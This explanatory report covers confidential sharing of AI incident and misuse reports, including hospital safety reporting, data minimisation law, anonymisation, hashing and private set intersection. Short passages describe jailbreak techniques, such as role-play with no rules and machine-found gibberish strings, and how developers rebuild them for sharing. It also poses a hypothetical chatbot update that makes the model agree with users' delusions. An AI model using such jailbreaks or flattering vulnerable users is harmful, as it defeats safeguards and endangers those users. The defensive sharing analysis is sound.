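US federal regulations treat a patient safety report as identifiable if it reveals the patient, the provider or the person who reported the event (eCFR). For providers and reporters, an expert can approve a report after documenting the method used and finding a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify them, even by combining the report with other reasonably available information (*Nonidentification of patient safety work product*, CustomsMobile's copy of the rule). Patient data must meet the separate standard in HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

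The PSO may keep a code that links a report back to the hospital, provided that nobody can translate the code into the hospital's identity and the PSO doesn't reveal how the link works. The PSO's own copy is therefore pseudonymised, while the copy recipients get is much closer to anonymised. Reports of AI errors are hard to anonymise without losing useful details. Other hospitals most need to know the tool, version and date, but these can identify the reporting hospital if it is the only one in the state that has bought the tool.

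### The national database

PSOs can also contribute to a national database, which could in principle reveal a faulty tool that no single PSO sees often enough to notice. They send reports in a standard form, the Common Formats, to a contractor called the PSO Privacy Protection Center. AHRQ's *How Does the NPSD Work?* explains that the contractor removes identifying details before passing the data on. HHS agencies never have access to the identifiable version.

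In 2022 the database received 200,110 reports, from only 3 of the 44 patient safety organizations (PSOs) that said they worked with hospitals. One PSO told the inspectors that it alone collects 500,000 a year. Only about half of the 44 use the Common Formats, and some have modified them so much that their data may no longer be comparable. PSOs also get little in return, because the published analysis consists mostly of broad trends, and a hospital couldn't tell from a rise in imaging errors which tool to switch off.

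Many hospitals don't trust the arrangement either. Some fear that HHS will punish them for what they report, and state courts disagree about how much the privilege covers. The inspectors suggested a system in which each hospital runs the same query on its own records and sends back only the result. A query could count how often radiologists had corrected the scan-reading tool since its update. This would ease much of the fear about leaks, but it would miss errors that nobody recorded.

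The effect of PSOs on patients is uncertain. Studies have found improvements at individual hospitals, but there is little research on the programme as a whole. Among hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, 27% suffered harm in 2008 and 25% in 2018. Many other things affect that rate, so little can be learned from it about PSOs, except that they haven't produced an obvious national improvement.

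AHRQ has since acted on two of the inspectors' four recommendations, and HHS OIG closed both in March 2026. One was to clarify how AHRQ protects the data and limits their use. The recommendations to coordinate better with other safety programmes and to use newer technology remain open. AHRQ will have to address them with far fewer people. AJMC (2026), citing KFF News, puts its staff at 74, down from roughly 300 in early 2025. AHRQ still publishes, and its *NPSD Data Spotlights* includes an automated analysis of 57,234 free-text reports from the year to June 2025, chosen from those that fitted none of the standard event types. The same method could probably find AI errors that reporters described but did not categorise correctly.

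### The cancelled federal plan and the voluntary guidance

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave HHS one year to set up a programme with PSOs specifically for AI errors. The programme would have defined how hospitals should identify clinical errors involving AI, written the specifications for a central repository and sent recommendations to care providers. It would have been fairly close to a health AI safety institute, but would not have tested models.

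The programme was still at an early stage when its one-year deadline passed. AHRQ's *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* (2024) announced an online public discussion of the programme's future for 15 November 2024, about two weeks after the deadline. On 20 January 2025 President Trump rescinded the order (Congressional Research Service, 2025), which removed the instruction to build the programme. The central repository seems never to have opened. In August 2026 ECRI, a US patient-safety non-profit, said that health care still had no central way to track how often AI tools give wrong answers, or how often those answers reach patients.

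In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued voluntary guidance for hospitals. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends confidential, "blinded" reporting to an independent organisation, which would share the lessons without naming the hospital. Reportable events include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp drop in performance after an update, so the missed haemorrhage would probably qualify. Hospitals would record such events in their existing incident systems and, where appropriate, send details to a PSO without identifying anyone. They would also use the FDA's channels if the tool is a regulated device.

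Using existing channels spares hospitals another form to fill in, and PSOs already have the legal privilege. However, the existing system sends very little to its national database. The guidance argues that voluntary reporting avoids a regulatory burden that could hold back innovation, but the limited success of voluntary reporting for ordinary errors weakens that argument.

One suggested channel is the Joint Commission's own process for serious events. A hospital that uses this process reports to its accreditor, and the rules for patient safety organizations (PSOs) deliberately bar accreditors from being PSOs, so a cautious hospital lawyer would probably prefer reporting to a PSO.

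The guidance also mentions CHAI's planned Health AI Registry as an example of voluntary reporting. CHAI's *Building Trust Together* describes the registry as supporting "model cards" (standard descriptions of AI products) and a shared intake route for vendors and health systems. A model card helps a hospital choose a scan-reading tool, but the hospital would need incident reports to learn that an update had broken it.

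### ECRI's new channel and the errors nobody reports

On 25 August 2026, ECRI added a route for AI errors and near misses to its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has taken reports about medical technology since 1972 (ECRI, 2026). Its clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a hazard, they can warn the manufacturer, regulators and other hospitals. These warnings could reach the scan-reading tool's other users much sooner than a national chart of imaging errors would.

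ECRI also co-runs a patient safety organization, which has collected more than 8 million reports of all kinds. The Problem Reporting Network is a separate service, so the Patient Safety Act's privilege may not cover what a hospital sends to it.

The number of AI errors is unknown. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These figures don't give an error rate, because a respondent who saw one mistake counts the same as one who saw fifty. It is perhaps more worrying that 35% weren't sure whether they had seen such an output, because many of them are the people who would have to report it.

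Few AI errors turn up in official reports. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), from Pennsylvania's state reporting programme, found very few reports that named AI as a cause. In most of the reports it examined, AI had helped, for example by spotting something on an image that a person had missed. In one of the exceptions, a new AI program reportedly sent staff so many notifications that they were slow to notice an urgent finding.

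The Pennsylvania analysts warn that they may be missing cases. Staff may not know that a device uses AI, or may leave it out of the report. If a clinician follows bad advice from a decision tool, the mistake may not emerge until much later. The analysts now ask reporters to include "AI" and the product's name when they describe what happened. This is an easy improvement, but it doesn't help when nobody notices the error.

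Automatic collection could help with that. The American College of Radiology runs a registry that gathers outcome data from certain AI tools at participating hospitals and reports back to each one. Joyce and colleagues say it can reveal trends faster than a single hospital could. In the haemorrhage example, such a registry might show that the tool's results had changed after the update before anyone filed a report. This only works where the tool's answer can be compared with a reliable outcome, which is easier for scans than for a chatbot's advice.

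### Regulators and investigators in the US and UK

The FDA collects reports of problems with medical devices, including AI products that it regulates as devices. Unlike a PSO, it can act against the manufacturer, but many documentation and administrative tools fall outside its authority. The AI tools that respondents to ECRI's survey encountered most often were ambient scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the notes. If a scribe invents a drug dose, the FDA may have no jurisdiction over the product, so a PSO or ECRI is likely to be the better place to report it.

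The FDA may soon learn more about the tools it does regulate. In November 2026 ECRI said it would work with the agency to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and that it was looking for US hospitals to help design the method (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. Who has that authority matters in the haemorrhage case, because a warning at midnight is of little use if only a committee can switch off the tool.

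In the UK, the equivalent reports go to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) through its Yellow Card scheme. Both patients and health workers can use the scheme, whereas most of the five PSOs that the US inspectors interviewed don't accept reports from patients. Patients may be the first to notice that their notes describe somebody else's symptoms, though they can't report a tool they don't know about.

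The MHRA also belongs to a regulators' network run by HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva. If one regulator finds that a tool has become unsafe, it can warn regulators in other countries where the tool is sold. A hospital would still report to its own regulator, so the network depends on the quality of national reporting.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body chooses which incidents to investigate, and the law generally stops it from disclosing what witnesses tell it, a protection known as a "safe space". This rule covers evidence gathered by an outside investigator, whereas the American privilege covers the hospital's own analysis. English investigators could question the radiologist, the managers who bought the tool and the vendor that updated it, then publish their findings without assigning blame. Because they can investigate only a small number of cases, they are better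 placed to explain a pattern of errors than to discover one.

### Harm to people who use general chatbots

*Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* (Blum, 2026) reports that ECRI named the misuse of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in health care as the most significant health technology hazard of 2026. Much of the harm could happen at home, where no hospital is involved. The Patient Safety Act protects reports by care providers, so it gives little protection to a mother who reports finding messages in which a chatbot encouraged her son to harm himself.

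The evidence is also split between organisations that rarely talk to each other. Suppose an update makes Company A's chatbot more likely to agree with users who believe their families are plotting against them. Company A has the conversations but doesn't know that two of those users later ended up in hospital. The emergency doctors who treated them can't see the conversations and may not think to ask about a chatbot.

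An intermediary could connect the two without collecting conversations. Doctors would report the product, the month and a general description of the harm. If several hospitals reported the same thing, the intermediary would ask Company A to look for the cause, and could suggest that Company B test its own model for the same behaviour.

None of the AI bodies described so far is an obvious place to report health harms from AI. An overly agreeable chatbot might count as a vulnerability under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but the Forum has no hospital members to report the harm. MITRE takes reports from anyone, but it designed its form for security incidents.

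Among health bodies, ECRI's new channel is probably the closest fit, because a psychiatrist could use it to report a suspected case and ECRI already warns manufacturers about hazards. ECRI would need a contact at each AI developer who can search the company's records, and a way to protect patients whose cases are distinctive enough for the developer to identify their accounts.

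## Deciding what to collect and what to remove

Company A's file on one of the thirty phishing accounts contains far more than anybody else needs. Besides the sign-up details and the phishing emails, it includes a question about a child's asthma inhaler, a draft letter to a divorce lawyer and the hidden instructions that Company A gives its chatbot. Data minimisation means collecting, keeping and passing on only the data needed for a stated purpose. Company A has to do most of the minimisation before it sends the report, because it can't reliably recall a report that twenty security teams have already copied.

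### Six decisions in order

An intermediary can treat minimisation as a series of decisions, each of which depends on the ones before it.

1. Fix the purpose. "Fighting misuse" would justify collecting almost anything. "Helping other developers find the people behind this phishing campaign" would not.
2. List the fields that the purpose needs, and build the reporting form from that list. If the form has a large box for "other evidence", people will paste chat logs into it.
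3. Filter at the contributor. If Company A never sends the asthma question, a break-in at the intermediary can't expose it.
4. Check at the intermediary. An analyst who has seen other reports may notice that a harmless-looking phrase identifies a particular hospital.
5. Limit retention. Each field gets a deletion date.
6. Limit onward use. Recipients agree in advance what they may do with a report and who else may see it.

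### The removal duty in US law

The 2015 Act covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information that is necessary to describe or identify a threat or a security weakness. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat and that it "knows at the time of sharing" to be personal information about a specific person. The company can have someone review the indicator or use software configured to remove this information, according to the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. Many privacy rules go further and cover anything that somebody could link to a person.

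*Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), written for companies by the US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice, gives the most useful official example, a phishing email. Companies can usually share the sender's address, the malicious link and the text of the email, even if some of this is personal information. They usually have to remove the recipients' names, but can often replace them with a description such as "senior management". If attackers hijack one employee's account at a large company, however, other firms may need that exact address, because blocking all the company's email would stop too many genuine messages.

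An intermediary that forwards a company's report has to do its own check. DHS and DOJ treat every transmission as a separate act of sharing, so the intermediary gets the Act's protections only if it also meets the Act's requirements.

Phishing fits the Act well, because the definition of an indicator includes ways of tricking legitimate users into defeating a security control. The Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, so an account that Company A banned for writing fake restaurant reviews would probably fall outside it. Jailbreaks are harder to classify, because one that makes an AI agent leak a customer's files threatens an information system, but one that produces instructions for making a poison may not. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) notes that the Act does not specifically address AI.

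Sharing something outside the Act can still be legal, but it gets none of the Act's protections, and ordinary privacy law applies in full. All new sharing could soon be in the same position, because a stopgap measure keeps the protections in place only until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

### What the GDPR requires

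The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to Company A if it offers its chatbot to people in the EU. The company then needs a legal basis for any use of personal data, including passing it to an intermediary. It must state its purpose when it collects the data, and the data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose. It can't later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose, or keep it in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires.

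For a private company, the most likely legal basis is "legitimate interests". Company A would have to show that it or somebody else has a legitimate interest in the sharing, that the sharing is necessary for that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Stopping a phishing campaign easily passes the first test. The second requires minimisation, because sharing the asthma question isn't necessary to stop the campaign.

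Recital 49 of the GDPR helps with the first test. It describes using personal data for network and information security as a legitimate interest, as long as the use is strictly necessary and proportionate. Recitals explain the GDPR's rules but are not binding. Recital 49 lists public authorities, computer emergency teams, communications providers and security companies. An AI developer isn't clearly on that list, although it could argue that its security team does the same work. Recital 47, which recognises preventing fraud as a legitimate interest, may suit a payroll scam better.

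The GDPR also requires an additional justification for any health information in the file, and may require one for an accusation that a named person committed a crime. A government AI institute can't rely on legitimate interests when it carries out its official tasks, so it would need a different legal basis, usually in national or EU law.

### One banned account, field by field

If the purpose is to help other developers find the people behind the campaign, Company A could divide its file on one account like this.

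| Field | What Company A has | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Dana Reed" | Drop | The name is probably false or stolen, so a search would mostly find innocent people |
| Email | The sign-up address | Hash | Company B only needs to check whether one of its own users has the same address |
| Payment data | One card number, which all thirty accounts used | Generalise to "the accounts shared a card" | The connection is useful, but the card may belong to a theft victim |
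| Network address | A rented server | Keep, with dates | Company B can search its records for it; an address that a whole hotel shares would be better left out |
| Full prompts | 412 messages, including the asthma question | Drop | Most are irrelevant, and Company A can keep the relevant ones in case of questions |
| Prompt pattern | Requests for a payroll notice, then for changes that get it past spam filters | Keep | Company B can recognise the same people under new names |
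| Model output | Sixty phishing emails | Generalise to one email, with job titles instead of names | The wording and link are useful, but the targets' names are not |
| Time | The exact time of each message | Generalise to dates and usual working hours | Exact times could identify someone when combined with other records |
| Suspected actor | A group, and the name of a possible member | Keep the group, with a confidence level; drop the name | A false accusation could follow an innocent person from company to company |
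| Countermeasure | The ban, and the rule that caught the accounts | Keep the ban and a general description of the rule | Attackers could use the exact rule to avoid detection |

Hashing the email address gives only partial protection, because someone who guesses the address can check the guess.

A different purpose would change several of these decisions. If the intermediary also wants to warn the hospital, the hospital needs the names of the employees the emails targeted so that it can reset their passwords, but not the operators' working hours. A single report for both recipients would give each of them information it doesn't need, so the intermediary should send two separate reports.

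### Conversation logs and jailbreaks

A few paragraphs of a conversation log can contain evidence of an attack, details of the user's private life and the developer's secrets. For example, a phishing operator might ask about their inhaler while requesting a better subject line. The log may also include the developer's hidden instructions, the scores its safety filters gave each message and, if the user pasted in stolen files, other people's data.

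DHS and DOJ say that sharing the entire contents of a hacked computer's drive may fall outside the Act, while indicators extracted from it can qualify. They also advise particular care with messages that users wrote. They don't discuss chat logs, but a sensible reading is that Company A should extract what it needs from the log and leave out the rest.

Extraction can make a report about a jailbreak useless if the jailbreak depends on its exact text. Some jailbreaks use a general trick that can be described in a sentence, such as asking the model to play a character with no rules. Others are strings of apparent gibberish that a program found by trial and error, and a recipient who learns only that "the user added unusual characters" has nothing to test.

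Company A can often solve this by rebuilding the jailbreak in a fresh conversation. Its engineers would copy the part that defeats the safeguard, attach it to an invented request and check that it still works. The result contains none of the user's personal details and can leave out Company A's hidden instructions. Rebuilding takes skilled staff some time, and it may fail if the attack built up gradually over fifty messages. In that case, Company A has to choose between sending an edited log to very few people and sending a description that may not help anyone.

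### Substitutes for the log

Recipients can often work with something that Company A derives from its logs. Each option has its own drawbacks.

| Substitute | What a recipient can do with it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | Understand the campaign and brief staff | Exact wording, and any detail whose importance the writer missed |
| Behavioural pattern | Search its own accounts for similar conduct | Certainty, because innocent users may behave the same way |
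| Classifier, a program trained to recognise the attack | Scan new prompts automatically | An explanation of why it flagged something; it may also reveal some of its training data |
| Test set of newly written prompts | Check whether its own model is vulnerable | Any information about who is attacking |

A test set suits jailbreaks, whereas a behavioural pattern is more useful for finding the phishing operators. Removing too much from a pattern can have a privacy cost of its own. Suppose Company B has 10 million accounts, and the prompt pattern wrongly matches one innocent account in 10,000. A search would flag

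10,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000 innocent users.

Suppose the report also gives a range of network addresses, which one innocent account in 1,000 has used. If the two are unrelated, only about one innocent user will match both. Leaving out the addresses would give the suspected criminals a little more privacy, but staff at Company B might then read the conversations of about a thousand innocent users.

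### How long to keep a report and who may use it

Network addresses go out of date quickly because a hosting company may rent the same server to somebody else next month. Prompt patterns usually last longer. An intermediary might therefore delete addresses after 90 days and review patterns once a year.

US law largely leaves members to decide how long shared information is kept and how it is used. The U.S. Code requires that the guidelines for federal agencies limit how long agencies keep personal information and provide for its timely destruction. The Act's sharing rules set no equivalent limit for private bodies, which may keep and pass on an indicator, subject to other laws and any lawful restrictions the contributor sets. Company A should therefore set a deletion date and list the permitted uses when it sends the report, unless the membership agreement already does so. The Frontier Model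 Forum's agreement, for example, already sets the permitted uses.

### Doing the removal by hand or with AI

Removing private information is the most common difficulty for people who share threat intelligence, according to *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026). Its survey covered 18 practitioners at five organisations, including security analysts, researchers and engineers. Eight had more than five years' experience. Respondents could choose several answers to each question or write their own.

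| Answer | Practitioners (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Making sure that shared intelligence doesn't expose private information is one of the biggest problems | 17 |
| Finding and removing private information is a promising use of AI | 14 |
| They lack confidence that AI would carry out sharing tasks correctly | 14 |
| AI might introduce inaccuracies | 13 |
| Weak controls might let AI break privacy or other rules | 12 |

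The practitioners distrust large language models but want help from them. Only three used them as a main way of analysing evidence. Thirteen shared intelligence as unstructured text and five in machine-readable formats such as STIX, so a filter that deletes certain fields would miss much of what they send. The sample is small, and none of the questions concerned chatbot logs, which probably contain more private information than the malware records that most of the practitioners work with.

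Vasan and colleagues also tested whether AI models could remove a victim's details from a report while leaving the attacker's. They inserted details of an invented victim, such as employees' names and internal network addresses, into published reports on real intrusions, then gave these to three models. The task is harder than finding every name or address, because a victim's server and an attacker's server can look the same in a report.

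| Model | Details missed, privacy first (of 92) | Harmless items removed, privacy first | Details missed, usefulness first (of 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| GLM 5.2 | 3 | 11 | 3 |

When the instructions prioritized usefulness, the models also left in many descriptions of the victim's industry, size and region, which together could identify it. All three models have stronger successors that may make fewer mistakes, but Vasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the lack of a policy on which details a report must keep and which can be removed. The field-by-field table is a simple version of such a policy, and an intermediary could give something like it to its analysts as well as to a model.

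Sending an uncleaned report to an outside AI company for cleaning would reveal the information that the cleaning is meant to remove. Company A can avoid this by using its own model. A hospital could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. GLM 5.2 is one such model, and it did about as well at redaction as the other two models.

### Whether anyone enforces the filters

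The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, warned that the government could use information it received under the 2015 Act for purposes far beyond cybersecurity, including prosecutions under the Espionage Act. A related objection is that nobody properly enforces the duty to remove personal information. There are some grounds for this, because a company only has to remove what it knows to be personal and unrelated to a cybersecurity threat, it does the checking itself, and the person concerned will probably never find out that it shared anything.

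Official reviews have found no such failures. The latest is the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers seven federal departments and offices in 2023 and 2024. Officials at all seven said they had not shared unrelated personal information and had received no notices about failures to remove it. Senior prosecutors could not recall a case in which information shared under the Act had served as evidence, though the Justice Department doesn't keep count. GAO, the audit office of Congress, also concluded in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that agencies had met the Act's requirements for removing personal information.

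These reviews offer only limited reassurance. GAO drew on earlier inspector general reports, as did the Congressional Research Service in noting that recent reviews had found no violations, so the three are not independent checks. The inspectors relied heavily on interviews and tested examples "as needed", without reporting how many. A lack of notices could mean that agencies made no mistakes or that nobody caught them. The reviews also concentrate on federal agencies, so they provide very little information about what private companies send each other.

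A random sample would be more convincing. If a reviewer checked 300 items at random and found no unrelated personal information, the true rate would probably be below about

3 / 300 = 1%,

using a standard approximation for 95% confidence. Even that would leave room for up to about 100,000 bad items among the 10.3 million that AIS took in during 2024. An intermediary for AI developers would handle far fewer reports, so an outside reviewer with access to the contributors' originals might be able to check every one.

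## Hiding who reported and who was reported

A report about the thirty phishing accounts could expose two parties. One is Company A, which may not want rivals or regulators to know that criminals used its chatbot. The other is the person behind an account, who may be a criminal, a theft victim or a customer whom Company A flagged by mistake. The two need separate protections, such as removing Company A's name and hashing the person's email address. Company A mainly wants nobody to be able to trace the report back to it, but a wrongly flagged customer needs someone to be able to do so.

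### How NASA hides the identity of pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

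The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to collect reports of such near misses, but it also penalises pilots who break its rules. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. NASA, which does not enforce those rules, has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how ASRS handles a report.

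1. A pilot files a report online or by post. Her name and contact details are on a separate part of the form, the identification strip. NASA stamps the report with the date and time.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA refers it to the authorities with her name still on it.
3. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA sends a warning without identifying details to whoever can fix the problem.
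4. Analysts combine reports about the same event into one record.
5. An analyst may phone the pilot to clear up anything confusing.
6. NASA returns the identification strip to her as a receipt and keeps no copy.
7. Analysts remove the remaining identifying details, check the record and add it to a public database.
8. NASA destroys the original report.

The order matters because analysts can phone the pilot only while they have her number, and two accounts of one event are easier to match before anyone makes the details less specific. Once the strip goes back to the pilot, she holds the proof that she filed the report. She may need it, because the FAA waives penalties for some accidental violations if the pilot reported them within ten days.

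Removing a reporter's name is easy, but analysts also have to remove details that could identify her indirectly, much as the experts who approve patient safety reports do. According to General Aviation News (2019), most reports on small aircraft refer to a "high-wing" or "low-wing" plane instead of the exact model, and NASA usually removes the airport's identifier too.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and about 8,800 a month in 2023, when the year's total was 106,087. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, written in 2025, puts the volume at about 126,000 a year. Airlines forward roughly 107,100 of those from their own reporting systems, so most reports have already passed through the pilot's employer. ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. The FAA said in 2021 that confidentiality had not been breached under NASA's management. The FAA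 helps run the programme, so this isn't an independent finding, but pilots have kept sending reports for fifty years.

### Why six members are harder to hide

A pilot's report is one of more than 100,000 a year, while the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has only six members. An outsider guessing at random which member sent a report has a one-in-six chance of being right. If the report describes a feature that only two members offer, such as an agent that makes phone calls, the chance rises to one in two. If the recipient is one of those two, it knows the other sent the report.

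Guessing who sent a report is also easier when some members send more reports than others. If Company A sends half of all reports, someone who always guesses Company A will be right half the time without reading any of them.

A contributor is easier to identify if the intermediary uses the same code name for it in every report. Suppose Company A is always "Member 4". One report from Member 4 mentions a feature that only Companies A, B and C offer, and another mentions one that only A, D and E offer. Only Company A fits both. Using a new code for each report would prevent this, but recipients could no longer tell when two reports came from the same source. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, similarly says in *Pseudonymisation Techniques and Best Practices* (2019) that fully random codes protect best but prevent any comparison between databases.

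One measure of this kind of exposure is *k*-anonymity. A set of records is *k*-anonymous if each record matches at least *k* − 1 others on every detail that could identify its subject. *Anonymity, Consent, And Other Noble Lies* (Reardon, Egelman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that birthday, ZIP code and gender are enough, without a name, to single out 87% of the US population. Publishing only the year of birth instead of the full birthday would put each person in a larger group of matching records.

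For a report from an AI developer, *k* is the number of members that could have sent it.

| What the report says about the source's product | Members it fits (*k*) | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that makes phone calls | 2 | Test its own phone agent straight away |
| An agent that uses outside tools | 4 | Test several products |
| A chatbot or agent | 6 | Very little |

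The numbers are invented, but *k* can never be more than six in a group of six. *k* also doesn't account for what recipients already know. If Company B has heard that Company A banned a group of phishers last week, even a vague report about phishing will point to Company A.

A larger group of contributors would hide who reported better than vaguer wording would. An intermediary that also took reports from cloud companies, security vendors and hospitals could attribute the phishing report to "an organisation that runs or uses AI" without removing the details of the attack. It could also release reports in batches so that their timing reveals less. If batching delayed reports by a week, that might be acceptable for a jailbreak that nobody is using yet, but it would be far too long for phishing emails that are already arriving.

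### Adding noise to published counts

Statistics can also expose a contributor. Suppose the FMF publishes how many of its members have seen a new attack technique. If five members have already said publicly that they saw it, a count of six exposes the last one.

Differential privacy limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to the count, so that changing one member's answer only slightly changes the probability of any published result. That probability can rise or fall by at most a factor of *e*^ε, and a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy.

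At ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that Company A had seen the technique could become at most about 73% sure after reading the result.

The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors are common and large ones are rare. One member can change the count by at most 1, so the noise has a scale of 1/ε. The FMF would round the noisy count, which gives the right whole number if the noise is smaller than one half. The probability of that is

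1 − *e*^(−ε/2) = 1 − *e*^(−0.5) ≈ 39%.

The published count would be off by one about 38% of the time, and by two or more about 22% of the time. If four members had seen the technique, the published count might be two or six.

Less noise would make the count more useful but quickly remove the protection. For the count to be right 90% of the time, ε must be about 4.6, which raises the factor to 100. The reader who started at 50% could then become 99% sure about Company A. Publishing the count repeatedly also weakens the protection, because a reader can average the noisy versions. Ten counts at ε = 1 each have a combined guarantee of only ε = 10.

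The same noise hardly matters in a large group. If 300 of 1,000 hospitals have seen a certain AI error, a count published at ε = 1 will be within five of the true number more than 99% of the time. Differential privacy therefore works well for a health body with many contributors but poorly for six developers. The FMF could use a cruder rule and publish only "fewer than three" or "three or more". That statement would always be true, although a reader who already knew about two members might still learn something about a third.

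### Hashing users' details

Hashing is the most common way to share a user's details without writing them out. A hash function always turns the same email address into the same code, and nobody can practically recover the address from the code. In the field-by-field example, Company A hashed the email address so that Company B could check it against its own customers' addresses.

Unfortunately, an attacker doesn't have to run the function backwards. He can hash every plausible input until one of the codes matches. For network addresses of the older and still very common type, IPv4, there are only 2^32 possibilities, or about 4.3 billion. At a billion hashes a second, trying them all takes

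4,294,967,296 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 4.3 seconds.

A modern graphics card can work at that speed. ENISA's test used an ordinary laptop, which still needed only 2 minutes and 16 seconds.

There are far more possible email addresses, but real ones are easy to guess. Reardon and colleagues obtained more than six million hashed addresses from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. They identified 88% of these by hashing about 1.7 billion addresses from publicly available data breaches. Password-cracking methods raised the figure to 97%. Even without breach data, they recovered more than half by generating typical addresses for popular email providers.

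A company with many customers may be able to match hashed email addresses to its users without guessing. In 2023 the FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had sent hashed email addresses to Facebook knowing that Facebook would work out whose they were. A hashed address is therefore pseudonymised at best. Company A wants Company B to be able to identify the phishing accounts this way, but it doesn't want a thief who steals the report to do the same, or Company B to work out the addresses of people who never used its service.

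A keyed hash mixes a secret key into the calculation, so a thief who lacks the key can't test guesses. But Company B also needs the key, because it has to produce the same codes to find matches. If all six members share one key, it doesn't protect users from the members, any of whom can still test all 4.3 billion network addresses.

The intermediary could keep the key to itself. Members would send it their addresses, and it would compute the codes and report any matches. This would stop members from testing guesses on their own computers, but the intermediary would see every address they send. A member could also submit guessed addresses as if they belonged to real customers, so the intermediary would have to limit and record each member's requests. ENISA suggests a variation in which several organisations each hold part of the secret, so that no single organisation, including the intermediary,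 could reverse a code and identify someone without the others.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Private set intersection lets two companies find which entries appear on both their lists without showing each other the rest. One common version has five steps.

1. Both companies use the same public method to turn each email address into a large number.
2. Each company raises its numbers to a secret power that only it knows, divides by a prime number they have agreed on, and keeps the remainders. This is called blinding.
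3. They exchange the blinded lists.
4. Each company blinds the other's list again with its own secret power.
5. They compare the results. The order of blinding makes no difference, because (*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*, so an address on both lists ends up as the same number.

In a small example, the prime is 23, Company A's secret power is 3 and Company B's is 5.

| Address | Starting number | After its owner blinds it | After both have blinded it |
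|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's first | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Company A's second | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Company B's first | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Company B's second | 13 | 4 | 18 |

The number 6 appears in both companies' final results, so they share one address. Company A sends its blinded list in random order but returns Company B's numbers in their original order, so B can tell which of its own accounts to investigate. Company B can't test guesses about A's other address, because it doesn't know A's secret power. With numbers this small, B could quickly find that power by trial and error, but real systems use numbers large enough to make this impractical.

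The main limitation is that Company B decides what to put on its list. It could add a journalist's email address and learn whether Company A has flagged her, because the calculation works the same way for a guess as for a real customer. Capping the size of the list doesn't help much when Company B has 10 million real customers, since a few thousand guesses would barely change the total. An auditor could check a random sample of the entries against Company B's account records, but if there were only a few guesses, the sample would probably not include them.

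The method also finds only exact matches, so it would miss phishers who signed up to Company B with new addresses.

### Lantern's approach to account signals

Lantern, a programme for fighting online child sexual abuse, already lets many companies share information about accounts. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023. When a member finds abuse on its platform, it can upload a "signal", such as a link, a file hash or an account name, for other members to check against their own services. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2025* breaks down the 983,602 signals that members shared that year.

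| Signal | Number in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web links | 574,702 | 58.4% |
| File hashes | 369,230 | 37.5% |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 | 3.3% |
| Account information | 6,941 | 0.7% |

Lantern had 31 member companies at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions, but only 15 had shared signals that year. Members reported acting against 31,504 accounts because of signals, in addition to any action taken by the company that shared the signal. That is far below the 102,082 accounts in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. The fall may not mean that Lantern became less useful, because members report results voluntarily and some are still changing how they count them. But the Tech Coalition also says that members shared less account information than the year before, which it wants to reverse.

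Lantern protects users mainly through human review. A member must manually review a case before uploading a signal. Recipients must investigate for themselves and can act only if the account breaks their own rules. If the suspected abuser is a minor, the signal goes only to the company directly concerned. The Tech Coalition also vets applicants and requires members to complete a yearly compliance review.

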